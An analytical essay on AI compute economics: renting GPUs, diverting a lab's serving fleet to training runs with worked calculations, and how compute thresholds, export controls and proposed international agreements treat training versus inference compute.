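A lab can get around some of these limits by trading machines with other companies. In December 2026, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out spare GPUs. *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026) adds that one well-known startup was doing this even though its main business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month. A broker expected developers to rent out their clusters whenever they weren't training a model.

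This market makes compute fungible between firms, because a lab can rent out machines that are bad for training and rent better ones instead of converting its own. Suppose a lab owns 10,000 H200s without a training network. SpaceX has been offering H200s at about $5 an hour, according to Parekh, so the lab might earn about $50,000 an hour by renting them out. At Ornn's price, that would pay for about 5,600 B200s, with about a quarter more total peak 16-bit throughput than the H200s. At the $10 to $12 an hour that SpaceX asks for its Blackwell GPUs, the lab would get roughly the same throughput as it gave up. The lab could therefore make the exchange with little or no loss of throughput, if it could find enough B200s on one fast network.

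Some developers can have surplus machines without overall demand being weak. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply, and Parekh reports that B200 rents had fallen about 9% from their peak in early November. But rents were still 40% higher than three months earlier on Ornn's index and 20% higher on SemiAnalysis's. McKay suggests that the problem may be allocation, with some firms holding capacity that others need. He cautions that the indexes rely mostly on neoclouds and provide little information about the largest cloud companies.

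### Contract length, location and cluster size

A lab that needs extra machines for a one-month run wants a short lease, but a developer with years left on its own lease wants a long-term tenant. McKay reports that prices for multi-year contracts have fallen considerably, so a developer that signed at a higher price might have to sublet at a loss.

SpaceX's contracts show how much the terms can vary. 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) reports that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month under a contract that runs until June 2029. Anthropic is due to pay $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, but after early 2027 its contract can end on 90 days' notice. Anthropic's executives have told analysts that the contract won't continue past the middle of the year, while Musk says Anthropic wants to rent more. A lab could finish a one-month training run within the notice period, but it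 could hardly plan a year's serving capacity around a contract that can end so soon.

Location restricts who can use a spare machine and for what. European data rules may prevent spare GPUs in Texas from serving a European customer, though they could still do training that doesn't involve the customer's data. American rules now restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, and the head of one neocloud told TechCrunch that this might return about a gigawatt of capacity to the market. Much of it is in Southeast Asia, where a lab could more easily use it for rollouts or some of its serving than for a training run based in the United States.

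Most rented clusters are also small. Ontiveros and colleagues found that a typical buyer looks for 64 to 8,000 GPUs. A lab that wanted 100,000 would need at least 13 leases of the largest size, probably at separate sites with no fast links between them. ServerNews' *Anthropic и OpenAI переключились на аренду небольших ИИ ЦОД* (2026) reports that even Anthropic and OpenAI are now looking for leases of 20 to 30 megawatts, enough for 10,000 to 15,000 GPUs at Fairwater's 2 kilowatts each. Sites this size are useful for serving and could train a model like Kimi K2, but a much larger run would have to span several.

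Larger single clusters occasionally become available. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic may give up a cluster of about 50,000 H200s that it rents from SpaceX, but the next tenant could start using it in early 2027 at the earliest.

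## How large a training reserve a serving fleet could supply

A lab that can't rent a large cluster in time could divert some of the machines that serve its users to training. This could suddenly make a training run much larger than planned, without the lab buying any chips. A forecast of AI progress based only on chip deliveries would miss such a jump.

### Who has relied on the idea

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson modelled how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, and gave about a 25% chance that this would take less than a year. Those fast cases similarly rely on developers quickly using a larger fraction of the world's chips for training. But no single lab controls most of the world's chips, and Davidson also noted that this kind of growth must eventually stop.

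Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues, using figures from mid-2025, that individual labs could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their total compute, even if that total grew more slowly. The shift would be gradual, so a lab could plan for it when choosing its chips and networks.

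Serving's share of compute also shrinks in AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) projects that the leading company will cut the share of its compute that serves outside customers from 33% in 2024 to 13% in late 2027. Most of the freed compute goes to experiments, which rise from 4% to 35%, while training runs fall from 40% to 20%. Dean calls these figures a best guess. He also doubts that OpenAI's chips in 2024, spread over at least three cloud companies, were connected well enough for a training run on more than about 100,000 H100s.

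Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that a lab decides how much compute to buy and has a target for training, but demand then determines the actual split between training and serving. Research gets less compute if customers want more than the lab expected, and gets the surplus if they want less. On this view, a lab has the most compute to divert to training when it has overestimated its sales.

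### The calculation

The gain depends on six quantities, each a fraction between 0 and 1:

- s, serving's share of the lab's total compute
- c, the fraction of serving compute on suitable chips
- n, the fraction of that with usable connections
- d, the fraction of that which the lab can take from users, or releasable demand
- e, how efficiently the diverted machines work compared with the training cluster
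- r, the planned run's share of the lab's total compute

added compute = s × c × n × d × e

size of the enlarged run ÷ size of the planned run = 1 + (s × c × n × d × e) / r

The next table works through two illustrations. The values are assumptions, chosen to reflect how much more demanding pretraining is than generating rollouts.

| | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Serving's share (s) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
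| Suitable chips (c) | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Usable connections (n) | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Releasable demand (d) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Relative efficiency (e) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Added compute, as a share of the lab's total | 5.6% | 14.4% |
| Planned run (r) | 10% | 10% |
| Enlarged run | 1.6 times the planned size | 2.4 times |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. In the pretraining illustration, a fleet of that size would add the equivalent of about 98,000 H100s to a run that already had 174,000. In 30 days at 40% utilisation, the added chips would do about 10²⁶ operations, roughly 35 times as many as were used to train Kimi K2.

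For reinforcement learning, the gain of 2.4 times also requires the learner to grow along with the supply of rollouts. The lab can enlarge the learner only by taking over training machines that previously generated rollouts, so the full gain is possible only if generation took at least 59% of the planned run's chip time. A typical published measurement is 63%, just above that threshold. If generation took only 40%, the run could grow to at most 1.7 times its planned size, however many serving machines the lab diverted. The calculation also covers only reinforcement learning on an existing base model, and a run that included pretraining would gain less.

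### Which assumptions matter most

Halving s, c, n, d or e halves the added compute, and doubling the planned run halves the proportional gain. Because these effects are equally large, the most uncertain quantities matter most. The table varies one quantity at a time. Its reinforcement learning figures apply only if the learner can keep up.

| Quantity | Range for pretraining | Enlargement | Range for reinforcement learning | Enlargement |
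|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving's share | 0.25 to 0.6 | 1.3 to 1.7 times | 0.25 to 0.6 | 1.7 to 2.7 times |
| Suitable chips | 0.5 to 1 | 1.4 to 1.8 | 0.8 to 1 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| Usable connections | 0.1 to 0.9 | 1.1 to 2.0 | 0.8 to 1 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| Releasable demand | 0.1 to 0.7 | 1.1 to 2.0 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 1.4 to 3.5 |
| Relative efficiency | 0.6 to 0.95 | 1.4 to 1.7 | 0.33 to 0.95 | 1.6 to 2.7 |
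| Planned run | 0.4 to 0.05 | 1.1 to 2.1 | 0.4 to 0.05 | 1.4 to 3.9 |

The size of the planned run matters most in both cases, and 10% of the fleet may be too low for a flagship model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 2024 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. OpenAI's fleet grew that year from the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s to 386,000, so it probably had around 200,000 in the middle of the year. The run would have used between a fifth and a half of that fleet. If the planned run uses 20% of the fleet, the two enlargements fall to 1.3 and 1.7 times.

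Annual spending gives a lower share, but it can understate how much of a fleet final training runs occupy while they are running. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the final runs of released models at 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If research and development took half of all compute, those runs would use about 5% of the year's compute. But if a lab packed them into three months, they would take about a fifth of its machines during those months.

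A 50% share for serving is near the top of the available estimates. According to Epoch AI's explorer, OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between serving and research and development, but serving took only about 26% of its compute spending in 2024. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $2.7 billion on inference and $4.1 billion on research and development, so serving's share was about 40%. That share may since have fallen to about 27%. Anthropic's prospectus gives $2.4 billion for serving customers in the first half of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports of about $9 billion in total compute spending over the same months, though the two figures may not cover the same costs.

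These shares exclude inference that cloud companies run for their own customers, which Epoch AI thinks might add about 25% to OpenAI's total compute. If OpenAI uses half of its own fleet for serving, an outsider who also counted the machines running that inference would overestimate its serving fleet by half.

The size of a lab's largest sites is a starting point for estimating how well connected its serving fleet is. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s at Amazon's campus in Indiana, or 42% of Epoch AI's estimate of its total. Nearly 90% of xAI's compute was at its two Colossus sites. But a lab's largest site is often its training cluster, and the machines left for serving may be much more scattered. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year.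 OpenAI's total compute has been growing slightly faster, so large sites may not be gaining as a share of its fleet.

A lab partly chooses how much of its serving fleet to release for training. DeepSeek's fleet averaged 18% below its peak on the one day for which it published data, so a lab with a similar pattern could divert about that much without turning anyone away, though mostly at night. Diverting 40% for several weeks would mean cutting users off or giving them less, and losing the revenue described earlier. There may be little spare capacity, since Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the industry isn't buying enough compute to meet full demand. If a lab stopped serving users entirely, the multiple would reach 2.4 in the pretraining illustration and 4.6 in the reinforcement learning one, assuming the learner could grow enough.

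The efficiency figure can be too high for pretraining because some methods slow the whole run, not just the diverted machines. Without any loss, the diverted machines would make the run 1.7 times as large. If the lab used DiLoCo with four islands, a penalty of about 6% would reduce this to 1.6. With eight islands and Epoch AI's less favourable penalty estimate, the run's effective size would be only 1.1 times the original. For reinforcement learning, if each diverted GPU added only a third as much as a dedicated one, as in one of the ROSE tests, the run would be effectively 1.6 times as large.

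A more cautious case uses Anthropic's 40% serving share, DeepSeek's 18% slack and a planned run that takes 20% of the fleet. If nearly all chips are suitable and the other values are unchanged, a lab that wants to keep all its users could expand a pretraining run to 1.1 times its planned size, or a reinforcement learning run to 1.3 times.

### Moving users to the worst training machines

Multiplying the fractions assumes that users are spread evenly across good and bad training machines. A lab could free up a larger training reserve by moving users onto the worse ones.

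Suppose a lab has 100 serving machines, of which 35 have both suitable chips and usable connections, as in the pretraining illustration. It can release 40% of demand, so the remaining users need 60 machines. Freeing 40% of the 35 suitable machines would give the lab 14 for training and enlarge the pretraining run 1.6 times. Moving all the remaining users to the other 65 machines would free all 35 and enlarge the run 2.4 times. The same approach would help reinforcement learning much less, enlarging the run 2.6 times instead of 2.4, because nearly all the machines can already generate rollouts.

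The other 65 machines would have to be able to run the same models, and some contracts and data rules would keep particular customers where they are. If a lab runs its busiest model on its newest and best-connected machines, the machines most useful for training would also be the hardest to free. A lab that expected to need the reserve could prepare by keeping its least flexible customers on its inference-specialised chips.

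### Compared with waiting for new hardware

A lab could also wait until its ordinary growth allowed a larger run. If compute grows by a factor of g each year and the run's share stays the same, the wait in months for an enlargement of G is:

12 × ln(G) / ln(g)

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, growth would match the increases in the two illustrations in about 6 and 12 months. Labs that grow faster than the industry would reach them sooner.

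| What grows | Growth each year | Wait for 1.6 times | Wait for 2.4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI capacity worldwide | 2.5 times | 6 months | 12 months |
| OpenAI's compute | About 4 times | 4 months | 8 months |
| Compute for the largest training runs | 5 times | 3 months | 7 months |

The last row uses the pace that Epoch AI thought labs could sustain for a year or two by giving training a larger share of their compute.

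Epoch AI estimates that a lab can rent up to a few thousand GPUs almost at once, but needs about half a year to buy tens of thousands and one to two years to build a data centre for more than that. Diverting serving machines would therefore be most valuable to a lab that needed far more GPUs than it could rent and couldn't wait for new hardware.

But a lab could enlarge a run more simply by training for longer. On an unchanged cluster, a 90-day run would have to be extended to about 140 days to do 1.6 times as much computation, and to about 220 days to do 2.4 times as much. Diverting serving machines would therefore save about seven weeks in the pretraining illustration and just over four months in the other. Those savings are much smaller than the growth comparison suggests, and if the lab trained for longer instead, it would not have to convert thousands of machines.

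A lab could also send new machines to training instead of serving. A fleet that grows fourfold a year gains about 12% a month, so a month's deliveries would more than double a run that uses 10% of the fleet. About two weeks of deliveries would match the gain in the pretraining illustration. The lab would have to delay serving more users, but existing users would notice no change. The main difficulty is that machines ordered for serving may arrive without the network needed for training.

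These gains are small in the context of Davidson's argument. His best guess was that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute (a measure that also counts better algorithms) as one able to do 20% of them. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying compute by 1.6 covers about 5% of that distance, and multiplying it by 2.4 covers about 10%. A lab also can't repeat the gain until its serving fleet has grown again.

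### Whether the reserve is growing

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* listed an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The higher figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Both limit serving, and newer chips have improved faster in both than in arithmetic.

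The 2.6 figure is the better guide for pretraining, because more memory bandwidth adds little to a job limited by arithmetic. Faster links between chips might make more serving machines usable. Growth in agent capacity could also free serving machines by reducing the number each user needs, but only if use grew more slowly than capacity, and the available evidence suggests that it hasn't. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts a shortage that raises the price of the best models and pushes everyday users to smaller ones.

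Reinforcement learning benefits more directly, since rollouts are much like the agent work that the index measures. But faster generation also makes the learner a bottleneck sooner. If generation became 1.8 times as fast relative to learning, roughly the difference between the two growth rates, generation's share of chip time would fall from 63% to 49%. Moving generation elsewhere could then enlarge a run at most 2.0 times, down from 2.4 in the illustration. So the reserve for rollouts would grow in absolute terms but shrink relative to the run it would enlarge.

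The reserve depends on how each lab splits its compute between serving and training, as well as on total capacity. Serving's share of OpenAI's compute roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025 while OpenAI's fleet grew more than fourfold, so its serving compute may have grown eightfold. Dean, by contrast, forecasts that serving's share will fall every year. Wider use of inference chips such as Jalapeño would also shrink the reserve for pretraining.

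### Data and preparation

A larger training run also needs more data. Labs usually increase a model's size and its training data together, so a pretraining run with 1.6 times the compute would have about 25% more weights and 25% more tokens. A run like Kimi K2's would go from 15.5 trillion tokens to about 19 trillion. A large lab may well have that much extra text, or could repeat some of what it has. A larger reinforcement learning run needs more tasks of suitable difficulty, or more attempts at the same ones.

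Labs also test their methods at smaller scales first. Epoch AI notes that it helps to know how well an algorithm scales before starting a much larger run. A learning rate or batch size that works for the planned model may fail for a bigger one. Even so, if labs have been increasing training compute around fivefold a year, an enlargement of 1.6 or 2.4 times is well below their usual yearly increase. They usually scale up after months of trial runs, so a lab would need to have tested the larger version before deciding to divert serving compute to it.

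A lab can't easily add weights to a model halfway through pretraining, which limits how suddenly it could scale up. Diverting serving machines to a pretraining run already under way would mostly let the run finish sooner or use more data. Reinforcement learning is more flexible because the lab can keep the same model and add rollout machines at any point.

### Taking compute from experiments instead

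Research machines may be an easier source of reserve training compute than serving machines. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% at its competitor Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

In the illustrations, half of the fleet serves users and 10% trains the planned model, which leaves 40% for other research. Suppose the lab could pause half of that research, and 80% of the freed machines had usable connections and worked at 90% efficiency. They would add the equivalent of 14.4% of the fleet to the run, making it 2.4 times as large. The increase is the same as in the reinforcement learning illustration, but these machines could also do pretraining. They already have training software, and no customer depends on them. Denain and Wu add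 that experiments often leave chips idle between runs or during debugging, so pausing them loses less computation than the machines could do at full use.

If the lab combined the research machines and the diverted serving machines from the pretraining illustration, it could run at 3.0 times the planned size. A lab would probably take machines from experiments before taking them from customers.

The order could change if experiments became more valuable than customers. In Dean's forecast, AI systems do most of the research by late 2027, and compute for experiments is a serious bottleneck. A company in that position might turn away users and shrink its serving fleet to keep experiments running, but it might give the machines to many small experiments instead of one large run.

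### When serving pays for training or speeds it up

Diverting serving machines also reduces the money available for training. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt, against compute costs of roughly $10 million. In his example, a lab spends $10 on inference and earns $50, leaving $40 to spend on training. If the lab diverts that $10 of compute to training, it loses the $40, which could have rented more compute. Diverting makes sense only if the lab can't find compute to rent or needs it before the money arrives.

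Serving may also speed up the lab's own research. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. If those agents run on the same machines as customers' requests, diverting machines to training without protecting the researchers' access would slow the people preparing the training run. The lab could take capacity only from customers, but if internal use kept growing, the fraction of the fleet it could release would fall.

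Amodei argues against training as much as possible because the returns diminish. In his simplified example, a lab spends $100 billion a year on compute, half on training and half on serving customers, who pay it $150 billion. Moving $20 billion from serving to training would increase its training compute by 40%, but would cost it $60 billion in sales if revenue per dollar of serving stayed the same. Since a model's improvement depends roughly on the logarithm of training compute, he thinks the extra $20 billion would be worth much less than earlier training spending.

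That reasoning applies to a lab's usual budget. A lab might accept a poor return for a month if it believed that finishing first would bring a lasting advantage, or if a government asked it to. But it would still need customers, because without revenue it couldn't raise money or sign contracts for the next year's compute.

### Why training and inference might stay similar in size

The calculation assumes that serving uses a large part of the fleet. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Developers can often reach the same quality either by training a model more or by using more computation each time they run it, for example by letting it reason longer or try several answers. A lab that spends far more on one than the other can therefore usually save money by splitting its spending more evenly.

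Suppose a lab uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times as much training lets it serve the same quality with a tenth of the inference, it can switch to 10 units of each and reduce the total from 101 to 20.

More generally, let T be training compute and I inference compute. Suppose that increasing training by β orders of magnitude (factors of ten) saves α orders of magnitude of inference. Moving a distance t along this trade-off leaves quality the same and changes the total to:

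10^(βt) × T + 10^(−αt) × I

At the cheapest point, a small change in t doesn't change the total. Taking the derivative at t = 0 gives βT = αI, so the best share for training is:

T / (T + I) = α / (α + β)

If α and β are equal, training and inference should each get half of the compute. If one more order of magnitude of training compute saves two of inference compute, training should get two-thirds. One use should get more than ten times as much compute as the other only if α and β differ by more than a factor of ten. Epoch AI relies on a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson, which found that techniques typically saved about one order of magnitude of compute in either training or inference in exchange for slightly more than one in the other.

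Epoch AI acknowledges that the argument has limits. A lab may exhaust the known ways to save inference compute, after which serving could grow much larger than training. The calculation also assumes the lab knows future demand, and it leaves out the extra memory constraints on inference. The calculation is consistent with OpenAI's roughly even split in 2025, but the 2024 figure of 26% shows that a lab can be far from an even split.

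If the argument is right, labs will keep serving fleets of about the same size as their training compute, and the reserve won't disappear as they grow. By the same argument, whether using the reserve would be sensible depends on what counts as training. If all research and development counts, a lab with a 50–50 split already uses the least compute for the quality it gets and has no reason to change the split. If only the planned run counts, the illustrations have 10 units of training for 50 of inference. With α equal to β, the same quality would take the least compute at about 22 units of each, so the lab should more than double the run.

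That second reading is too favourable to diversion, because developing a model also requires experiments. The savings would also come too late to help with a sudden run. A better-trained model might let a lab serve its users with fewer machines, but the lab has to keep serving them with the old model until the new one is ready.

### What outsiders could observe

Users would probably be the first to notice a large diversion, but it would look to them like an ordinary shortage. Tighter usage limits would be better evidence of diversion if use was flat, no new product had come out, and the lab's known capacity was still growing.

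A lab whose serving fleet was growing fourfold a year could avoid even these signs by holding back new capacity for training. The pretraining illustration takes 14% of the serving fleet, or about six weeks of growth. The reinforcement learning illustration takes 36%, or about four months of growth. Outsiders would see only that the service had stopped expanding, which they could easily blame on late data centres.

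An electricity supplier would learn more from power use. If a site suddenly lost the daily cycle typical of serving, it might have switched to pretraining, or its operator might have filled the quiet hours with bulk requests. Rollouts would be especially hard to distinguish from bulk requests.

Public monitoring is better at measuring how much compute exists than how it is used. The tracker described in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites. It could help show that a lab's capacity had grown while its service hadn't. The cloud companies that host the machines could see more, including large transfers of gradients between sites. But regular downloads of new weights might look like ordinary software updates.

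Company accounts might eventually reveal that serving compute had been diverted to training for a whole quarter, if research spending jumped while revenue and the cost of serving fell. A month-long run would be much harder to detect, especially at a company that spends as much as Anthropic, whose compute and infrastructure spending was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

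## Rules that treat training and inference compute differently

Governments need to tell training from serving because several of their rules depend on the difference. The EU, California and New York place extra duties on developers whose models took a lot of compute to train. American export controls have limited chips in ways that slow training more than serving. Some campaigners want an international agreement that would restrict large training runs but let existing models keep running.

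### Thresholds on training compute

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than expected for its training compute, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

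California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act originally used a different definition, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the state adopted California's definition almost word for word in March 2026.

| Law | Threshold | Compute that counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions | In force since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
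| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | The same as California | In force from January 2027 |

The EU has the most detailed counting rules. In an annex to its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to count the forward passes that generate training data as training compute, unless the data is public. This includes discarded data, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. Rollouts fit this description because the learner trains on text that the model generated and the lab normally keeps private, though the Commission doesn't mention them by name.

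Counting rollouts can push a model over the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Suppose pretraining takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations and the learner uses another 3 × 10²⁴ in reinforcement learning, for a total of 9 × 10²⁴. If the model generates four tokens for each token the learner trains on, the rollouts add 4 × 10²⁴ operations and bring the total to 1.3 × 10²⁵.

Developers can leave out of their count the compute used for testing a finished model, for experiments that produced only knowledge, for training a "parent" model whose answers the new model learns to imitate, and for training a reward model (a model that scores attempts). The list of exceptions doesn't include running a reward model to score rollouts.

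The Commission accepts compute estimates within 30% of the true figure. One permitted method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation. Utilisation is low during rollouts, so developers using this method need to avoid assuming a pretraining figure. A thousand H100s generating rollouts for 30 days at 8% utilisation do about 2 × 10²³ operations. A developer that assumed 40%, which is normal for pretraining, would report five times the actual number.

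These counting rules may have changed since the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) in July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes guidelines on the same subject from 2026, but dates them to April in one place and July in another.

California has no such annex. Its definition, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes computing for reinforcement learning, which is most naturally read to cover rollouts, since reinforcement learning requires them. The definition is less clear about generated data used in pretraining. New York's first version also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its outputs, but the state dropped that part. New York's regulator can write further rules, so it could settle how to count generated data.

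All three laws apply to a model regardless of which machines trained it. A developer can't avoid a threshold by training on its serving fleet, and it may be able to cross one without buying any chips. In the earlier pretraining illustration, the diverted serving machines alone did about 10²⁶ operations in a month, ten times the EU threshold. A regulator can therefore infer little from chip purchases about whether a model exceeds a threshold, and has to rely on the developer's records. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year and consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered.

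Under a separate EU test, companies that adapt someone else's model take on a provider's duties if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Cursor's additional training of Composer 2.5 used more than five times the compute that went into the base model.

The thresholds are also becoming outdated. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*) that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold, which dates from 2023, and that the Commission hadn't committed to updating it. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but Mayer Brown's list of the changes doesn't include the compute threshold. The American threshold was meant to cover frontier models, but Anthropic, a leading lab, says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it.

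### Export controls on chips

American export controls restrict chips based on what they can do, regardless of how the buyer plans to use them. The first version, from October 2022, restricted chips that had both fast arithmetic and fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links. DeepSeek worked around this limit when it trained V3 on H800s.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped its test of link speed and relied on arithmetic speed instead. The department scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number. A second test divides that score by the chip's area. The H20 does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 2,368, just under a limit of 2,400. An H100 scores about 15,800.

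The score leaves out memory, which matters more than arithmetic for decode. Based on published speeds, Nvidia's Groq 3 scores 9,600, four times the H20's score, although the H20 is much better for training.

The H20 limits slow pretraining much more than reinforcement learning. On the same number of chips, pretraining takes almost seven times as long on H20s as on H100s. If memory bandwidth sets the speed of generation and arithmetic sets the speed of learning, a reinforcement learning run that spends 63% of its time on generation on H100s would take about three times as long on H20s, and one that spends 87% would take only 1.6 times as long. A control designed around training therefore becomes much less effective as generation takes up more of the work.

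The US government has since paid more attention to memory. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. That summer it agreed to grant licences. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licence applications for some faster chips, including the H200, case by case. To qualify, a chip must stay below limits on both arithmetic score and memory bandwidth.

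Chip limits don't cover renting, so Chinese companies could use advanced chips in foreign data centres without importing them. Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, advanced chips now need a licence if they are in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

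A test based on the customer and the amount of computing power works well for fungible hardware, because nobody has to work out whether a rented server is training a model, generating rollouts or answering users. But it can also cover a company that only wants to serve its own users.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, expects export controls to become less effective at limiting the spread of AI if capabilities depend more on inference, because many more companies can supply inference than can supply a large training cluster. This seems right for controls aimed at big clusters but is less convincing for controls on the total number of chips, since a country short of chips will also be short of inference.

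### Agreements that would limit training

The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until developers can build it safely. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) summarises the agreement's three limits. They apply to training runs, so they would not by themselves stop anyone from running an existing model.

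The limits are far lower than those in current law. The last two columns of the table show how long H100s would take to reach each limit at 40% utilisation, on a network good enough for training.

| Limit | What would happen above it | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations | Developers would have to declare the run, get approval and accept oversight | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
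| 10²³, for post-training | Nobody could do the run | 3 days | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Nobody could do the run | 29 days | 7 hours |

A training run the size of Kimi K2's is almost three times the highest limit, and Cursor's additional training of Composer 2.5 took at least 160 times the post-training limit. Today's serving fleets are very large by comparison. Epoch AI's figures put OpenAI's fleet alone at the equivalent of roughly 870,000 H100s at the end of 2025.

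Under such an agreement, existing machines would matter more than new construction. Stopping all new data centres would prevent future growth, but the machines already in operation could still exceed every limit many times over. Inspectors would have to know what those machines were doing, not just count buildings or chip deliveries. The agreement would also need a rule on whether rollouts count towards the limit of 10²³ operations, because they can make up more than half of the operations in reinforcement learning.

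Limits on communication between servers would constrain pretraining more than reinforcement learning.

Fungibility also makes an agreement easier to accept. Developers who stopped training could keep earning money from their clusters by serving customers, so they would lose much less than if the machines had to stand idle. But they could also switch the machines back to training if the agreement collapsed.

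### Whether inference scaling undermines thresholds

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, argued in a February 2025 essay for Forethought that inference could make it unworkable to govern AI by training compute. The essay describes two ways this might happen.

In the first, a model becomes more capable after training because it does more computation for each answer. Ord uses a rule of thumb in which ten times as much inference improves a model as much as 10^0.7 (about five) times as much pretraining. By that rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference performs like one trained with 10^(24 + 4 × 0.7), or nearly 10²⁷. Its ability would then be well past the American threshold, while its training compute would still be below the European one. Ord doubts that regulators could fix this by adding inference to the total, because they would then be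 regulating how people use a model instead of the model itself.

In the second, a lab uses the extra inference during training. The model thinks for a long time about many problems, and a new model learns to give the same answers without thinking as long. The lab then repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way, by learning to predict the moves it would choose after searching ahead. It eventually played at a professional level even without the search. Ord worries that a lab could improve its models quickly in private while the public saw only older ones.

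Ruiloba Portilla replied in August 2026 by comparing published test results for models with different amounts of training. The single-author work came from a MIRI fellowship and doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's view. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations used 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁴ used 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude requires increasing inference compute by 1.4 orders of magnitude.

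That is almost exactly Ord's exchange rate, since 1 divided by 0.7 is 1.4. The token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is closer to 1.2 orders of magnitude. Each token also takes less compute on a smaller model, so if the larger models had about three times as many weights, the smaller ones needed only about five times as many operations. Both corrections make the trade easier, which supports Ord's side.

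The main disagreement is over how far inference compute can substitute for training compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores level off beyond some number of tokens in models from every period, and that models with more training scored higher at the same number of tokens. On this evidence, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations can't match one trained with 10²⁷ just by generating more tokens. Ord accepts that scores plateau but expects labs to keep raising the number of tokens at which this happens, and Ruiloba Portilla's results show that this number has generally grown. The data is limited, most of the tests cover science, mathematics and coding, and the training figures for closed models are estimates. The data also excludes repeated sampling, in which a model makes many attempts and a checker picks the best, which could extend the gains on tasks with checkable answers.

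Ord had already softened the claim by then. In October 2025, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published a revised version of the paper, noting that the views were Ord's and not the organisation's. Ord now writes that inference scaling "complicates" thresholds instead of breaking them, and sees no need to abandon them because the most capable models will probably still be those with a lot of training compute. Regulators could instead set a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, or judge models by tests that allow plenty of inference. The EU could rely more on such tests because the Commission can already designate models by capability, but California would have to change its law.

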